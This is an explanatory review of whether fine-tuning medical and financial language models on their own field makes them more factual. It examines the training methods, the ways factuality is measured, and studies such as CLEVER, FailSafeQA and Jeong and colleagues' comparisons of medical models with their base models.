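# Does domain fine-tuning make medical and financial language models more factual, and what does it cost?

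## What domain fine-tuning is and how factual accuracy is measured

Domain fine-tuning takes an existing general language model, which has learned from text of every kind, and trains it further on material from a single field, such as journal articles, clinical notes, company filings or exam questions. The original is called the base model, and the result is a specialised model. Part of the appeal is practical. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) lists high usage fees, a lack of transparency and worries about patient privacy as obstacles to using the big commercial models in clinics. A cheaper open model avoids some of these problems.

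People also expect a model trained on a field to make fewer factual errors in it. Researchers disagree about whether it does, partly because they train their models differently, count errors differently and compare against different models. Most of their tests are in medicine, and there is less evidence on finance.

### From general model to specialised model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights over huge quantities of text until the predictions are good. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining as the stage at which a model acquires grammar, world knowledge and the ability to reason.

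Continued pretraining extends a model's original training with text from one field. The documents themselves are the training material, so nobody has to write questions or mark answers. *MedLLM* (2026) reports that Meditron, a medical model built on Meta's Llama 2, was trained on 48.1 billion tokens of PubMed articles, abstracts and clinical guidelines. In finance, *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (2024) describes training on 70 billion tokens of filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including annual reports, proxy statements and records of insider trading. Developers hope the model will learn the field's facts along with its vocabulary. But Jeong and colleagues point out that developers seldom disclose what a general model was trained on, so it may have already seen the "new" medical text and learned some of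 its facts.

BloombergGPT, probably the best-known financial model, falls outside this definition because its developers trained it from scratch, as *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) notes. It therefore has no base model to compare it with to see what the financial text added.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on instructions or questions paired with the answers the developers want. The medical model Med42 learned from exam questions and medical flashcards. For *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) wrote roughly 1,000 training examples modelled on earnings summaries and management discussions. Each example had an instruction, an input text and a response in a professional style. For a second version of their model, they added 500 question-and-answer samples on accounting and financial analysis, and 2,000 calculations.

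Continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning differ in which tokens count towards the model's error. In continued pretraining every token counts, as in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), which trained a 14-billion-parameter model on text generated from Brazil's official clinical guidelines. In supervised fine-tuning, developers often mask the question and count only the answer, as in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries. The model then practises producing answers of a certain form, including their length, their tone and how readily they give a figure. Researchers don't always distinguish the two methods by name. Jeong and colleagues call both Med42's training on exam questions and Meditron's training on journal articles "domain-adaptive pretraining".

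Developers can also train on preferences or rewards. Usually, people rank alternative answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. When answers can be checked, developers can do without the human judges. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) describes sampling alternative responses to financial problems and rewarding them according to the outcome. These methods train the model on scores for its own answers instead of text to copy, so they improve factuality only to the extent that the scores reflect factual accuracy.

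Fine-tuning all 7 billion or 70 billion weights of a model takes a lot of expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the hardware needed by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Suppose one of the model's weight matrices, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains only two thin matrices, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096), and adds their product to W, so that the model computes with W + BA. Together, B and A contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. The 8 is the adapter's rank. QLoRA saves more memory by storing the frozen weights at four bits each. Both work with any of the training methods above.

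Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, say that LoRA helps models avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. But training a small adapter can still change a model's output a lot. Li and Liu used QLoRA at rank 8 for a single pass over their data, and the resulting model wrote summaries very differently from its base model.

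### True to the world, or true to the document

Factuality is agreement with what is true in the world, while faithfulness is agreement with a document the user supplied. "Hallucination" can mean a failure of either, which causes some confusion.

*Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a financial example of a factuality error. Asked for the chief executive of the insurer Assicurazioni Generali, BloombergGPT correctly named Philippe Donnet, while the general model GPT-NeoX named three other people. The models had no document to consult, so these were closed-book answers and the error was one of factuality. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with a hypothetical article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming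 that the agency rejected it. The summary is unfaithful because it contradicts the article, whether or not the article is correct. If the article were wrong, a summary that repeated its error would be faithful but false.

An unfaithful statement can also be true, when a model adds a correct detail that the source leaves out. But *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) found that more than 90% of the material that summarising models added was erroneous. Those models were much weaker than today's, and the pretrained ones did better than the others, so the figure is surely out of date.

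Abstention matters in both medicine and finance. A model that cannot reliably recall a children's dose should decline to give one, and a model summarising a management letter that contains no revenue figure should not supply one. Training on calculations exercises what Li and Liu call "numerical competence", which is getting a calculation right when someone asks for it, but not "numerical discipline", which is producing no absolute number when the input contains none.

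Researchers differ in how they score a model's "I don't know" answers. Wang and colleagues class them as non-factual but non-hallucinated, a category that also includes correct but incomplete answers. Other researchers exclude "I don't know" answers before scoring or give them zero. A specialised model can look better or worse than its base model depending on the method.

### Four ways of measuring

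The multiple-choice exam takes the least effort to run. MedQA and MedMCQA, two standard medical sets, draw on licensing and academic exams. Scoring can be mechanical, with no need for a judge. In their tests without further training, Jeong and colleagues allowed each model to output only an answer letter and took the letter with the highest probability. But the model cannot abstain under this method, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Kocaman and colleagues object that such a test examines a single token, while doctors want a written answer. They also worry about leaked questions, citing research in which ChatGPT could fill in a deleted answer option 57% of the time on MMLU, a widely used exam collection.

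Financial tests such as FinQA require calculations over data from financial statements, so they measure competence but not discipline, in Li and Liu's sense of the terms. Open questions with a reference answer partly address this. The Brazilian guideline project produced 890 such questions, some as specific as a recommended paediatric dose, and used GPT-4.1 to judge each response correct or incorrect against the reference. A single verdict still leaves out a lot of detail when an answer runs to several paragraphs.

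Long answers can be checked claim by claim. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and look each one up in a chosen source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports, averaged over answers. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and checked the results against Wikipedia. ChatGPT produced about 35 facts per biography and scored 58%. Facts near the end of an answer were wrong more often than facts near the beginning, which is a good reason not to judge a model on short answers alone. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *DAHL*, applied the same approach to biomedicine with 8,573 questions drawn from research papers.

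Min and colleagues state that FActScore rests on three assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is never debatable, the source doesn't contradict itself, and all facts matter equally. Biographies roughly meet these assumptions. Medicine fits less well, since a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong publication year. The score also measures only precision, so a model can score well by saying very little. ChatGPT declined to answer 14% of the prompts, and those cases are excluded from its score, as "I don't know" answers are in DAHL.

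VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, so advice, opinion and metaphor don't count against the model. It searches for evidence in up to ten Google results per claim instead of in Wikipedia, then sorts the claims into supported and unsupported.

The label "unsupported" covers both contradicted claims and claims that the search results could not settle. When human annotators checked 320 claims, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 unresolved. Song and colleagues merged the last two groups, so about 94% of the "unsupported" claims in that sample had not been shown to be false. If specialised models write more technical sentences than their base models do, and search snippets cover technical matters badly, some of those sentences will be labelled unsupported because they are obscure. The checker can also misread the search results. *How Does Response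 Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes an earlier search-based checker, SAFE, wrongly accepting that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations because of repetitive and misleading snippets.

### Working out F1@K

VeriScore's other change was to give credit for coverage, with a formula taken over from SAFE. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer and C the number of all claims extracted from it. Then:

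- precision P = S / C
- recall R = S / K, with a ceiling of 1
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set K for each subject area to the median number of claims across all the tested models. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) uses K = 19 for paragraphs of about 200 words.

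With K = 19, an answer with 20 claims, 16 of them supported, has a precision of 16/20 = 0.80, a recall of 16/19 = 0.84 and an F1 of 0.82. An answer with 8 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1.00, but its recall is 8/19 = 0.42 and its F1 is 0.59. The last column of the table below shows the results for K = 8, and the third row adds a long, careless answer.

| Supported claims | Precision | Recall, K = 19 | F1, K = 19 | F1, K = 8 |
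|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 19 of 30 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

At K = 19, the answer with eleven unsupported claims scores well above the one with none, but at K = 8 it scores lower. The score therefore rewards coverage as well as accuracy, and K sets how much coverage is enough. There is no agreed value for K. *FactAlign* (2024) reports F1 at K = 100, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets K to the median number of supported claims, whereas Song and colleagues used the median number of all claims. As a result, scores from separate studies can't be compared, even when both are called VeriScore.

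Under this formula, an answer of "I don't know" has no supported claims and scores 0, the same as an answer in which everything is wrong. FActScore would leave it out of the average. A model that learned to decline more often could therefore score higher on FActScore and lower on this formula without any change in the facts it can recall. Abu Ahmad and colleagues found only a weak correlation (r = 0.22) between the two kinds of score, which they attributed mainly to the different evidence sources.

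### Asking experts, and checking against the source

Researchers can also ask experts to compare models' answers. For CLEVER, Kocaman and colleagues had doctors write 500 new test cases, to avoid using cases a model might have seen in training. Medical evaluators then compared different models' answers on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness, without knowing which model had written which. They could choose either answer, call it a tie ("neutral"), or reject both ("none"). The last option is sensible because evaluators would otherwise have to reward the less bad of two bad answers.

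A preference only ranks the answers. It doesn't measure how many errors the winning answer contains or how serious they are, and a tired specialist can miss a fluent mistake. Panels tend to be small because doctors' time is expensive. This study's independence is also a concern, because John Snow Labs trained two of the three models and its staff ran the study, and the paper describes the evaluating physicians as external hires in one passage and as employees in another. Blinding helps reduce bias, though evaluators may recognize a model by its style.

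The natural way to test faithfulness is to check an output against its source document. Older automatic scores such as ROUGE count the words a summary shares with one written by a human, and Maynez and colleagues found that these scores were poor indicators of faithfulness. Later tools check whether the source entails each sentence. One of these tools, FactCC, gives a yes-or-no answer and can't distinguish a loose paraphrase from an invention, as *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) points out.

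Li and Liu built a three-level check for financial summaries. The first level detects amounts with a currency marker ("USD 1.3 billion"), the second detects bare quantities ("3.3 billion"), and the third detects vaguer claims that imply a quantity ("revenue increased"). They ran it on 240 texts, half of which contained no absolute figures. For that half, the first level is nearly foolproof, because any sum of money in the summary must come from outside the text.

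The check is less reliable on the half with figures. On excerpts from real annual reports, it flagged 35% of the base model's summaries for invented currency amounts, which Li and Liu attribute to amounts the model had copied correctly. The same rule would presumably flag correct copying by a specialised model, so on those texts the difference between two models' rates is more informative than either rate alone. The check's vaguest level also wrongly flagged plain paraphrases such as "remained stable".

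Checks of this kind don't detect what a summary leaves out. One of Li and Liu's models got stuck repeating a single sentence on some inputs, which lowered its fabrication rate. These checks also can't detect errors that were already in the source.

### Better than which model?

A specialised model can be compared with its own base model or with the best general model available. The first comparison isolates the effect of the extra training, because the two models share an architecture and a size, but only if the test is fair to both. To make it fair, Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately. The second comparison mixes the effect of the training with differences in size, age and everything else about the two systems.

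A specialised model may improve on its base and still perform worse than a newer general model. Jeong and colleagues mention that Llama-3-8B, a general model, ranked above the 70-billion-parameter Meditron on a public medical leaderboard in 2024. A specialised model may also outperform a well-known competitor only because its base was already good at the task, rather than because of its domain training.

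Studies often test whether a fine-tuned model improves on its base model or whether it outperforms other available models, then draw conclusions about the question they didn't test. Of nine medical models whose original papers Jeong and colleagues reviewed, three had never been compared with their base models. CLEVER compares its specialised models with GPT-4o, which helps a hospital choose between them but provides little evidence of what the medical training contributed. Comparisons between available models also go out of date with every new release. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a comparison by researchers at NYU Langone in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 100 questions from physicians. The report doesn't establish that either product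 runs on a fine-tuned model, so the result isn't conclusive evidence against fine-tuning.

Researchers hold three positions on whether domain fine-tuning makes models more factual. Kocaman and colleagues argue that training on medical data can make even a small model more factual than a much larger general one. Jeong and colleagues think that good general models may already have enough medical knowledge that the extra training adds little. Li and Liu argue that fine-tuning itself makes a model less cautious, so that it fabricates more than before.

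## The case that specialised models are more factual

The first argument for specialised models is that general models can misread specialist language. Djagba and Younoussi Saley (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications*, point to words such as "yield" and "derivative", which have a different meaning in finance. A model trained mostly on general text may pick the wrong sense and give a fluent but wrong answer. Medical abbreviations and jargon pose the same problem. Kocaman and colleagues say that standard medical benchmarks rarely test whether a model can handle them, or the semi-structured format of real patient records.

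Supporters also argue that training on the exact task teaches a model what to extract and what to leave out. Suppose a doctor gives a model a long clinical note and asks for the bone marrow smear findings. The right answer may be a single phrase. A general model might add background on the disease and a remark about prognosis, either of which could be wrong. A model trained on thousands of notes paired with good answers should learn to give only the phrase.

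The last argument for specialised models is that a hospital or bank worried about privacy can run a small one on its own machines. John Snow Labs advertises a small medical model that needs a single commodity graphics processor. A small general model can also run on site, so privacy is a reason to choose the specialised model only if the extra training makes a small model good enough to replace a large one. Kocaman and colleagues set out to show that it does.

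### Doctors compare a small medical model with GPT-4o

The CLEVER study compared GPT-4o with two medical models from John Snow Labs, one with 8 billion parameters (weights) and one with 70 billion. The main results concern the small one. The doctors who wrote the 500 cases drew on de-identified records, case reports and research papers, and at least two other physicians reviewed each case. The cases fell into four groups of about 125:

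- summarising a patient's history or treatment
- extracting a specific finding from a clinical note
- answering questions about a research abstract or short report
- answering open medical questions with no document, such as which biopsy techniques confirm a malignant bone tumour

On summarisation, the blinded evaluators preferred the small medical model's factuality 47% of the time and GPT-4o's 25%, and called 22% of cases a tie. The medical model also led 48% to 25% on relevance and 42% to 25% on conciseness. On extraction, its factuality lead was narrower, 35% to 24%, with a third of cases tied. It led by 12 points on relevance and 13 on conciseness. Kocaman and colleagues report the medical model's largest factuality lead on the research questions, where the evaluators often called relevance a tie.

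Results on the open questions were much closer. The medical model led GPT-4o by 5 points on factuality but did not beat it on relevance. Kocaman and colleagues find this understandable, since GPT-4o was trained on far more text and has broader knowledge to draw on when there is no document to read.

According to the paper's abstract, doctors preferred the medical model "45% to 92% more often" overall. These figures are relative, so they sound more dramatic than the scores themselves. A score of 48% is 92% higher than a score of 25%, but the medical model still did not win more than half of the summarisation cases.

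Some of these leads are also small enough that chance could explain them. If each summarisation case produced one verdict, the factuality result was about 59 wins to 31, a gap at least that wide being likely less than one time in a hundred if the two models were equally good. The extraction result was about 44 wins to 30, and equally good models would produce a gap that wide more than one time in ten. The 5-point lead on open questions is about six cases.

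### What the doctors disagreed about

Kocaman and colleagues, to their credit, checked whether their evaluators agreed with one another, and found almost no agreement on factuality when the small model was compared with GPT-4o. Three doctors independently judged a shared set of cases, and their agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, on which 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. For individual doctors' ratings of factuality, the correlation was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the version of the formula. When the doctors repeated the exercise two weeks later, they kept about 83% of their verdicts. So each doctor was fairly consistent, but they seem to have had different ideas of what made an answer more factual.

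The medical model's lead could come from the doctors' shared preference for something other than accuracy, such as brevity. Random disagreement among them can't explain it, since that would help both models equally. The doctors agreed most about conciseness, and Kocaman and colleagues say their models' lead there may come from training that focused on brevity. A doctor who likes a short answer may also mark it as the more factual one. The study did not count the errors in each answer, which would settle whether the preferred answers were more accurate.

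The developer's role in the study is another problem. Kocaman and colleagues later say that the doctors who served as evaluators were outside contractors who had worked with the company before, which may explain the paper's contradictory description of them. They also say that the doctors had no part in developing the models and had not seen the models' outputs before the study. They rightly recommend that future studies use fully independent auditors.

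GPT-4o is now an old model to compare against. On its website, John Snow Labs claims first place on 15 medical benchmarks against newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by up to 15 points. This partly addresses the concern about GPT-4o's age, but John Snow Labs sells the product it is evaluating.

The most serious gap is still the missing comparison with the base model. Without the base model's results on the same 500 cases, we can't tell whether the small model was already good at summarising notes or medical training greatly improved it.

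### From BloombergGPT to the LLM Pro Finance Suite

Bloomberg presented an early specialised model for finance in *BloombergGPT* (2023). According to *FinGPT* (2023), which describes a rival open-source project, the model had about 50 billion parameters and took 0.65 million GPU hours to train, at a cost of $2.67 million. *FinGPT* also warned that such a model could quickly go out of date, because markets change and retraining is costly.

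General models were improving quickly as well. Djagba and Younoussi Saley say that specialised financial models were better than GPT-4 at analysing sentiment and reading regulatory documents, but that GPT-4 was generally stronger at broader reasoning. FinMA, the open financial model they tested, did well at sentiment and classification but struggled with numerical reasoning and summarisation. Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, say that earlier specialised models often became obsolete soon after a new generation of general models came out.

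Caillaut and colleagues, who work for the company Dragon LLM, therefore started from strong general models and trained them further. Unlike the CLEVER study, they compared each trained model with its own base model. This makes theirs the most informative of the favourable studies, even though they too were testing their own products.

They fine-tuned five models, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, on about 2 million samples in English, French and German. Just over half of the samples were financial. The rest included translation, general text, and examples of answering from retrieved documents (8%). The data combined raw documents for continued pretraining with questions and answers for supervised fine-tuning. A large general model screened the material for accuracy and clarity, and also screened the answers for conciseness.

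The clearest gain came on a simple closed-book test, in which Caillaut and colleagues asked each model what a financial acronym stood for and checked whether the answer contained the right expansion.

| Base model | English, before | English, after | French, before | French, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
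| Qwen 3 32B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

All five models improved in both languages. After fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama slightly outscored the untuned 70-billion-parameter one in English, as supporters of small specialised models would predict. This is a real but narrow gain in factuality. The models had no document to copy from, and the comparison was the right one, but the company wrote the test itself, and even the best model got nearly half of the English acronyms wrong.

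The broader results don't match the paper's claim that its models "consistently outperform all baselines" on financial benchmarks. Caillaut and colleagues give detailed scores for the three largest models on 13 English tasks, including the acronyms. The fine-tuned Qwen beat its base on 11 of them. The fine-tuned Llama won 7 and lost 6, and the fine-tuned Gemma won 5, lost 4 and tied 4. Many of these tasks involve classifying text, for example by sentiment, so scores on them are weak evidence about factual errors.

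### When the documents are supplied

Caillaut and colleagues also tested the three largest models on financial questions with the relevant documents in the prompt, and the results were mixed. With specialisation, the rate of incorrect claims fell from 0.34 to 0.22 for Llama, from 0.21 to 0.12 for Qwen and from 0.21 to 0.18 for Gemma. The rate of correct claims also fell, from 0.87 to 0.81 for Llama and by less for the others. Faithfulness to the documents dropped from 0.90 to 0.84 for Llama and from 0.87 to 0.82 for Gemma, and stayed at 0.85 for Qwen.

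The scoring is partly to blame. The base Llama's rates of correct and incorrect claims add up to 1.21, so they can't be shares of the same set of claims. Another language model judged the answers, and Caillaut and colleagues give an example of a serious error it made. A document listed two figures for net cash from operating activities, 5,641 and 9,108, without showing which year each belonged to. Asked for the 2023 figure, the fine-tuned Llama replied "$5,641", which matched the reference answer apart from the missing "million". The base Llama gave 9,108 in a full sentence. The judge scored the short answer 0.20 for faithfulness and the long one 1.00, although both cash figures came from the document.

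Caillaut and colleagues trained their models to answer succinctly, and they believe this is the main reason for the lower faithfulness scores. They may be right, but one bad verdict doesn't show that the whole drop is an artefact. All three fine-tuned models also scored slightly lower on faithfulness than their base models under a second scoring method with two different judge models. Caillaut and colleagues also found that the reference answers in the test sets were poor, which weakens the favourable results on error rates as much as the unfavourable results on accuracy.

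### Financial tasks designed around users

In *UCFE* (User-Centric Financial Expertise), Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), from two Chinese universities and a research group called The Fin AI, tried to design tasks closer to what people want from a financial assistant. They surveyed 804 people, including students, finance professionals, regulators and members of the public, but only to help design the tasks, not to rate models. The 17 tasks contain 330 questions in all and range from summarising the risks in a prospectus to detecting insider trading.

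GPT-4o simulated the user, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the resulting conversations in pairs. Yang and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Three finance models ranked highest: Tongyi-Finance-14B at 1157, CFGPT2-7B at 1156 and Writer's Palmyra-Fin-70B at 1128. GPT-4o followed at 1118. Under the Elo formula, the top model's 39-point lead means it should win about 56% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. This is a narrow lead, though an impressive one for models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. A fourth finance model, the 70-billion-parameter XuanYuan3, scored only 913, level with the general Llama-3.1-70B.

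Yang and colleagues say that financial models consistently outperformed their "original backbone models", but they compared some of them with newer relatives of those backbones. Tongyi-Finance, for instance, was built from Qwen-14B but compared with Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 856. If anything, this makes the win more striking, because the newer general model should have been harder to beat. But the comparison doesn't measure what the financial training added, since the two models also differ in other ways.

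The ratings also reflect much more than factual accuracy. Claude's instructions covered six criteria, including accuracy, hallucination, depth, clarity and conciseness. The 8-billion-parameter Llama finished 135 points above the 70-billion-parameter version, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the larger model's wordiness. They found no significant overall correlation between length and rating, but ratings that can penalise wordiness this heavily are a poor guide to which model makes fewer factual errors.

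Yang and colleagues checked the AI judge, Claude, against two other judge models, which produced similar rankings, and against 15 finance professionals and students, who each reassessed ten results. The human ratings correlated with Claude's at 0.78. These checks support the ranking as a measure of preference, though the human sample was small.

### A finance model that declines to answer

Writer, a company that sells both general and specialised models, studied the question by looking at whether models abstain from answering. In the talk *Building Trust in Enterprise AI*, the company's chief technology officer, Alshikh (2025), says that general models were reaching 80% to 90% accuracy on benchmarks. People inside Writer wondered whether building finance and medical models was still worthwhile, so they designed a test to find out.

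*Expect the Unexpected* (Kamble, Russak and colleagues, 2025) describes that test, FailSafeQA. Its 220 items are built on the annual reports that American companies file with the SEC, most of them longer than 16,000 tokens. Some versions of each item make the question harder to understand, with misspellings, missing words or lay language ("Why did the company make more money in 2017?"), and another corrupts the document with scanning errors. A good model should still answer all of these. In two further versions, the document is missing or comes from a question about a different company, and a good model should say that it can't answer.

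Kamble and colleagues use "robustness" to mean success on the answerable versions and "context grounding" to mean success on the unanswerable ones. A model gets credit for robustness on an item only if it handles every answerable version acceptably. The judge was again a language model, Qwen2.5-72B.

| Model | Robustness | Context grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin-128k (finance) | 0.83 | 0.80 |
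| Qwen2.5-32B (general) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI o3-mini (general) | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o (general) | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Writer's finance model had the best grounding of the 24 models tested. When the document was irrelevant, it responded properly 95% of the time, against 52% for GPT-4o. This shows that a finance model can be good at declining to answer rather than fabricating.

Palmyra-Fin's lead doesn't show that financial training made it more cautious. Qwen2.5-32B, a model without special financial training, scored within 0.01 of it, a gap of about four answers out of 440. Kamble and colleagues didn't report results for Palmyra-Fin's base model, so its caution may come from that base or from general training in when to refuse. Palmyra-Fin's lead was clearer on writing requests, such as for a blog post, where it scored 0.65 and the best general models scored 0.55. But only 17% of the items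 were writing requests, so that gap amounts to seven or eight answers.

The overall ranking depends on a choice of weights. Kamble and colleagues combine robustness R and grounding G into a compliance score:

compliance = 1.25 × R × G / (0.25 × G + R)

This gives extra weight to grounding, which is reasonable if an invented answer does more harm than an unhelpful one. Palmyra-Fin and Qwen2.5-32B are effectively tied. Palmyra-Fin leads 0.81 to 0.80 under this weighting, but Qwen leads 0.82 to 0.81 with equal weights, when the formula becomes 2RG / (R + G).

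Alshikh concluded from these results that Writer should keep building specialised models. The results support the premise that high benchmark accuracy can hide a tendency to answer without evidence. But a general model of moderate size does just as well, which makes the conclusion harder to accept.

### Thirteen cases in cardiology and respiratory medicine

Medical models have also beaten much newer and larger competitors, at least in one specialty group. In *MEDSYN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 image-reading models on difficult published cases, most from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case combined a medical history with evidence such as scans, laboratory results and microscope slides. In one task, the models chose the final diagnosis from four options.

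In cardiology and respiratory medicine, three medical models averaged 64.1%. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 60.0%, and large open general models averaged 46.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that medical fine-tuning captures relationships specific to these fields, such as the link between the shape of an electrocardiogram and the heart's electrical activity.

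Every score in this group is a multiple of one thirteenth (76.92% is 10 out of 13, and 38.46% is 5 out of 13), so the group contained only 13 cases, seven in cardiology and six in respiratory medicine. The medical models' lead of 4.1 points is about half a case per model. Two of the medical models got 10 right, as did Claude Opus 4.5, and the third medical model got 5. One surprising result of this size among eight specialty groups isn't worth explaining.

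Across all 398 English cases, the medical models scored between 28% and 39% and the proprietary ones between 58% and 65%. Comparing medical models with their base model gives a better argument for fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues identify Qwen2.5-VL 7B as the base of two of the medical models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu. The base scored 33.9%, Lingshu 36.9% (12 more correct diagnoses) and HuatuoGPT-Vision 38.7% (19 more). These are modest gains on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%.

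Extra text in the patient's record also affected the two medical models more than the base model. When Chen and colleagues removed the written history and examination findings and left only the test evidence, Lingshu's accuracy rose by 7 points and HuatuoGPT-Vision's by 3.5, while the base model's barely changed. So, at least for this task, the extra training hadn't taught the medical models which parts of a record to ignore.

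### What the favourable results have in common

Most of the good results came from tasks that gave the model the relevant material. CLEVER is the clearest example, because it tested the same models on both kinds of task. The medical model led in factuality by 22 points on summaries and 11 on extraction, but by only 5 on questions without a document. Palmyra-Fin's success in FailSafeQA was likewise in handling a document, or the lack of one, and had little to do with how much finance it knew.

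Training on the task itself is just as plausible an explanation. Kocaman and colleagues say they fine-tuned their small model on summarisation and question answering as well as on medical text, so the tasks with a document were also the ones it had been trained on. Their study can't separate the two influences, and neither guarantees an improvement. Dragon LLM trained and tested its models on document-based questions, and their faithfulness mostly fell slightly.

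The acronym test is the exception, since the models had to answer from memory and all five improved on their base models. But the training partly resembled the test. Caillaut and colleagues generated practice questions from the key terms in financial documents, and their example asks for the formula for earnings per share (EPS). Training on such questions should make a model better at saying what EPS stands for. The acronym scores don't show whether the model would also make fewer mistakes in a page of financial analysis.

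## The case that general models already know enough

Developers train general models on as much text as they can gather, including a lot of freely available medical writing. The Pile and S2ORC, two public collections that developers often use for pretraining, already contain research from PubMed, the US government's database of biomedical literature. According to Jeong and colleagues, almost all the medical models they tested also relied mainly on PubMed for their extra training. Continued pretraining may therefore partly repeat articles from the original training, and a model probably learns less from an article the second time.

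Papers that introduce medical models usually report gains, but Jeong and colleagues attribute many of these gains to unequal comparisons. For example, Clinical-Camel-70B's developers compared their medical model with GPT-4, which has a different design and size. Meditron's developers trained their 70-billion-parameter model on practice questions from the MedMCQA exam, then compared its score on that exam with the score of Clinical-Camel, which had not been trained on those questions.

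The argument applies only to public text. A general model's training data is unlikely to include a particular hospital's records or a bank's internal memos, and it can't include anything published after training ended.

### Ten medical models and their base models

Jeong and colleagues compared each of ten medical models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, with its base model on the same tests.

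The tests came from 22 text datasets. Some contained exam-style questions about medical knowledge. Eight were based on clinical notes, with questions such as whether a patient had diabetes, whether a statement followed from a note, or what an ambiguous abbreviation stood for. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), used only exam-style questions and tested seven of the models. The notes are a useful addition because they are very different from journal articles. Doctors write them in a hurry, with a lot of jargon and many grammatical errors.

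Language models are sensitive to the layout of a prompt, so Jeong and colleagues searched for the best prompt for each model on each dataset. They combined 11 layouts, one standard and ten randomly generated, with ten different sets of three worked examples. They tried all 110 combinations on up to 500 practice questions and kept the one that gave the model its highest accuracy. For tests with no worked examples in the prompt, they searched over the layouts alone.

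They then used the bootstrap to check whether each difference in accuracy could be due to chance. They drew a new set of questions at random from the test, equal in size to the original, so that some questions appeared more than once and others not at all. They calculated the difference between the two models on the new set, repeated the procedure 10,000 times, and took the range that held the middle 95% of the differences. They counted a win for the medical model if the whole range was above zero, a loss if it was all below zero, and a tie if it included zero.

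| Test | Medical model won | Tied | Medical model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Each percentage is a share of all model-dataset pairings. On knowledge questions without examples, the medical models won 8 of 89 comparisons. Only BioMistral-7B, a medical version of Mistral 7B, won more often than it lost both with and without examples, but its accuracy was fairly low.

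The bottom row of the table, which looks the worst for medical training, rests on only 30 comparisons, 17 of which the medical models lost. Full-length notes left no room in the prompt for worked examples, so Jeong and colleagues had to drop five of the eight note datasets. Two of the remaining three were about abbreviations. This is a narrow basis for any conclusion about how medical models read patient records.

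Some of the losses also had little to do with medicine. In the main tests, the models wrote their answers freely and the text had to match the correct option, so a model that repeated the whole list of options got no credit. BioMedGPT-LM-7B often refused to answer questions about notes or wrote something irrelevant, and without examples it lost on every note dataset. When Jeong and colleagues reran the tests with the models restricted to an answer letter, it won half of the same comparisons and lost 37.5%.

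The restriction had a similar effect across the knowledge tests. The medical models' loss rate fell from 34.8% to 14.6% without examples, and from 38.2% to 14.6% with three examples. Ties rose to 68.5% and 74.2%, respectively. So the medical models often had as much knowledge as their base models but were worse at giving answers in the required form, which is still a real defect in a product. Under both scoring methods, the medical models rarely beat their base models on knowledge questions.

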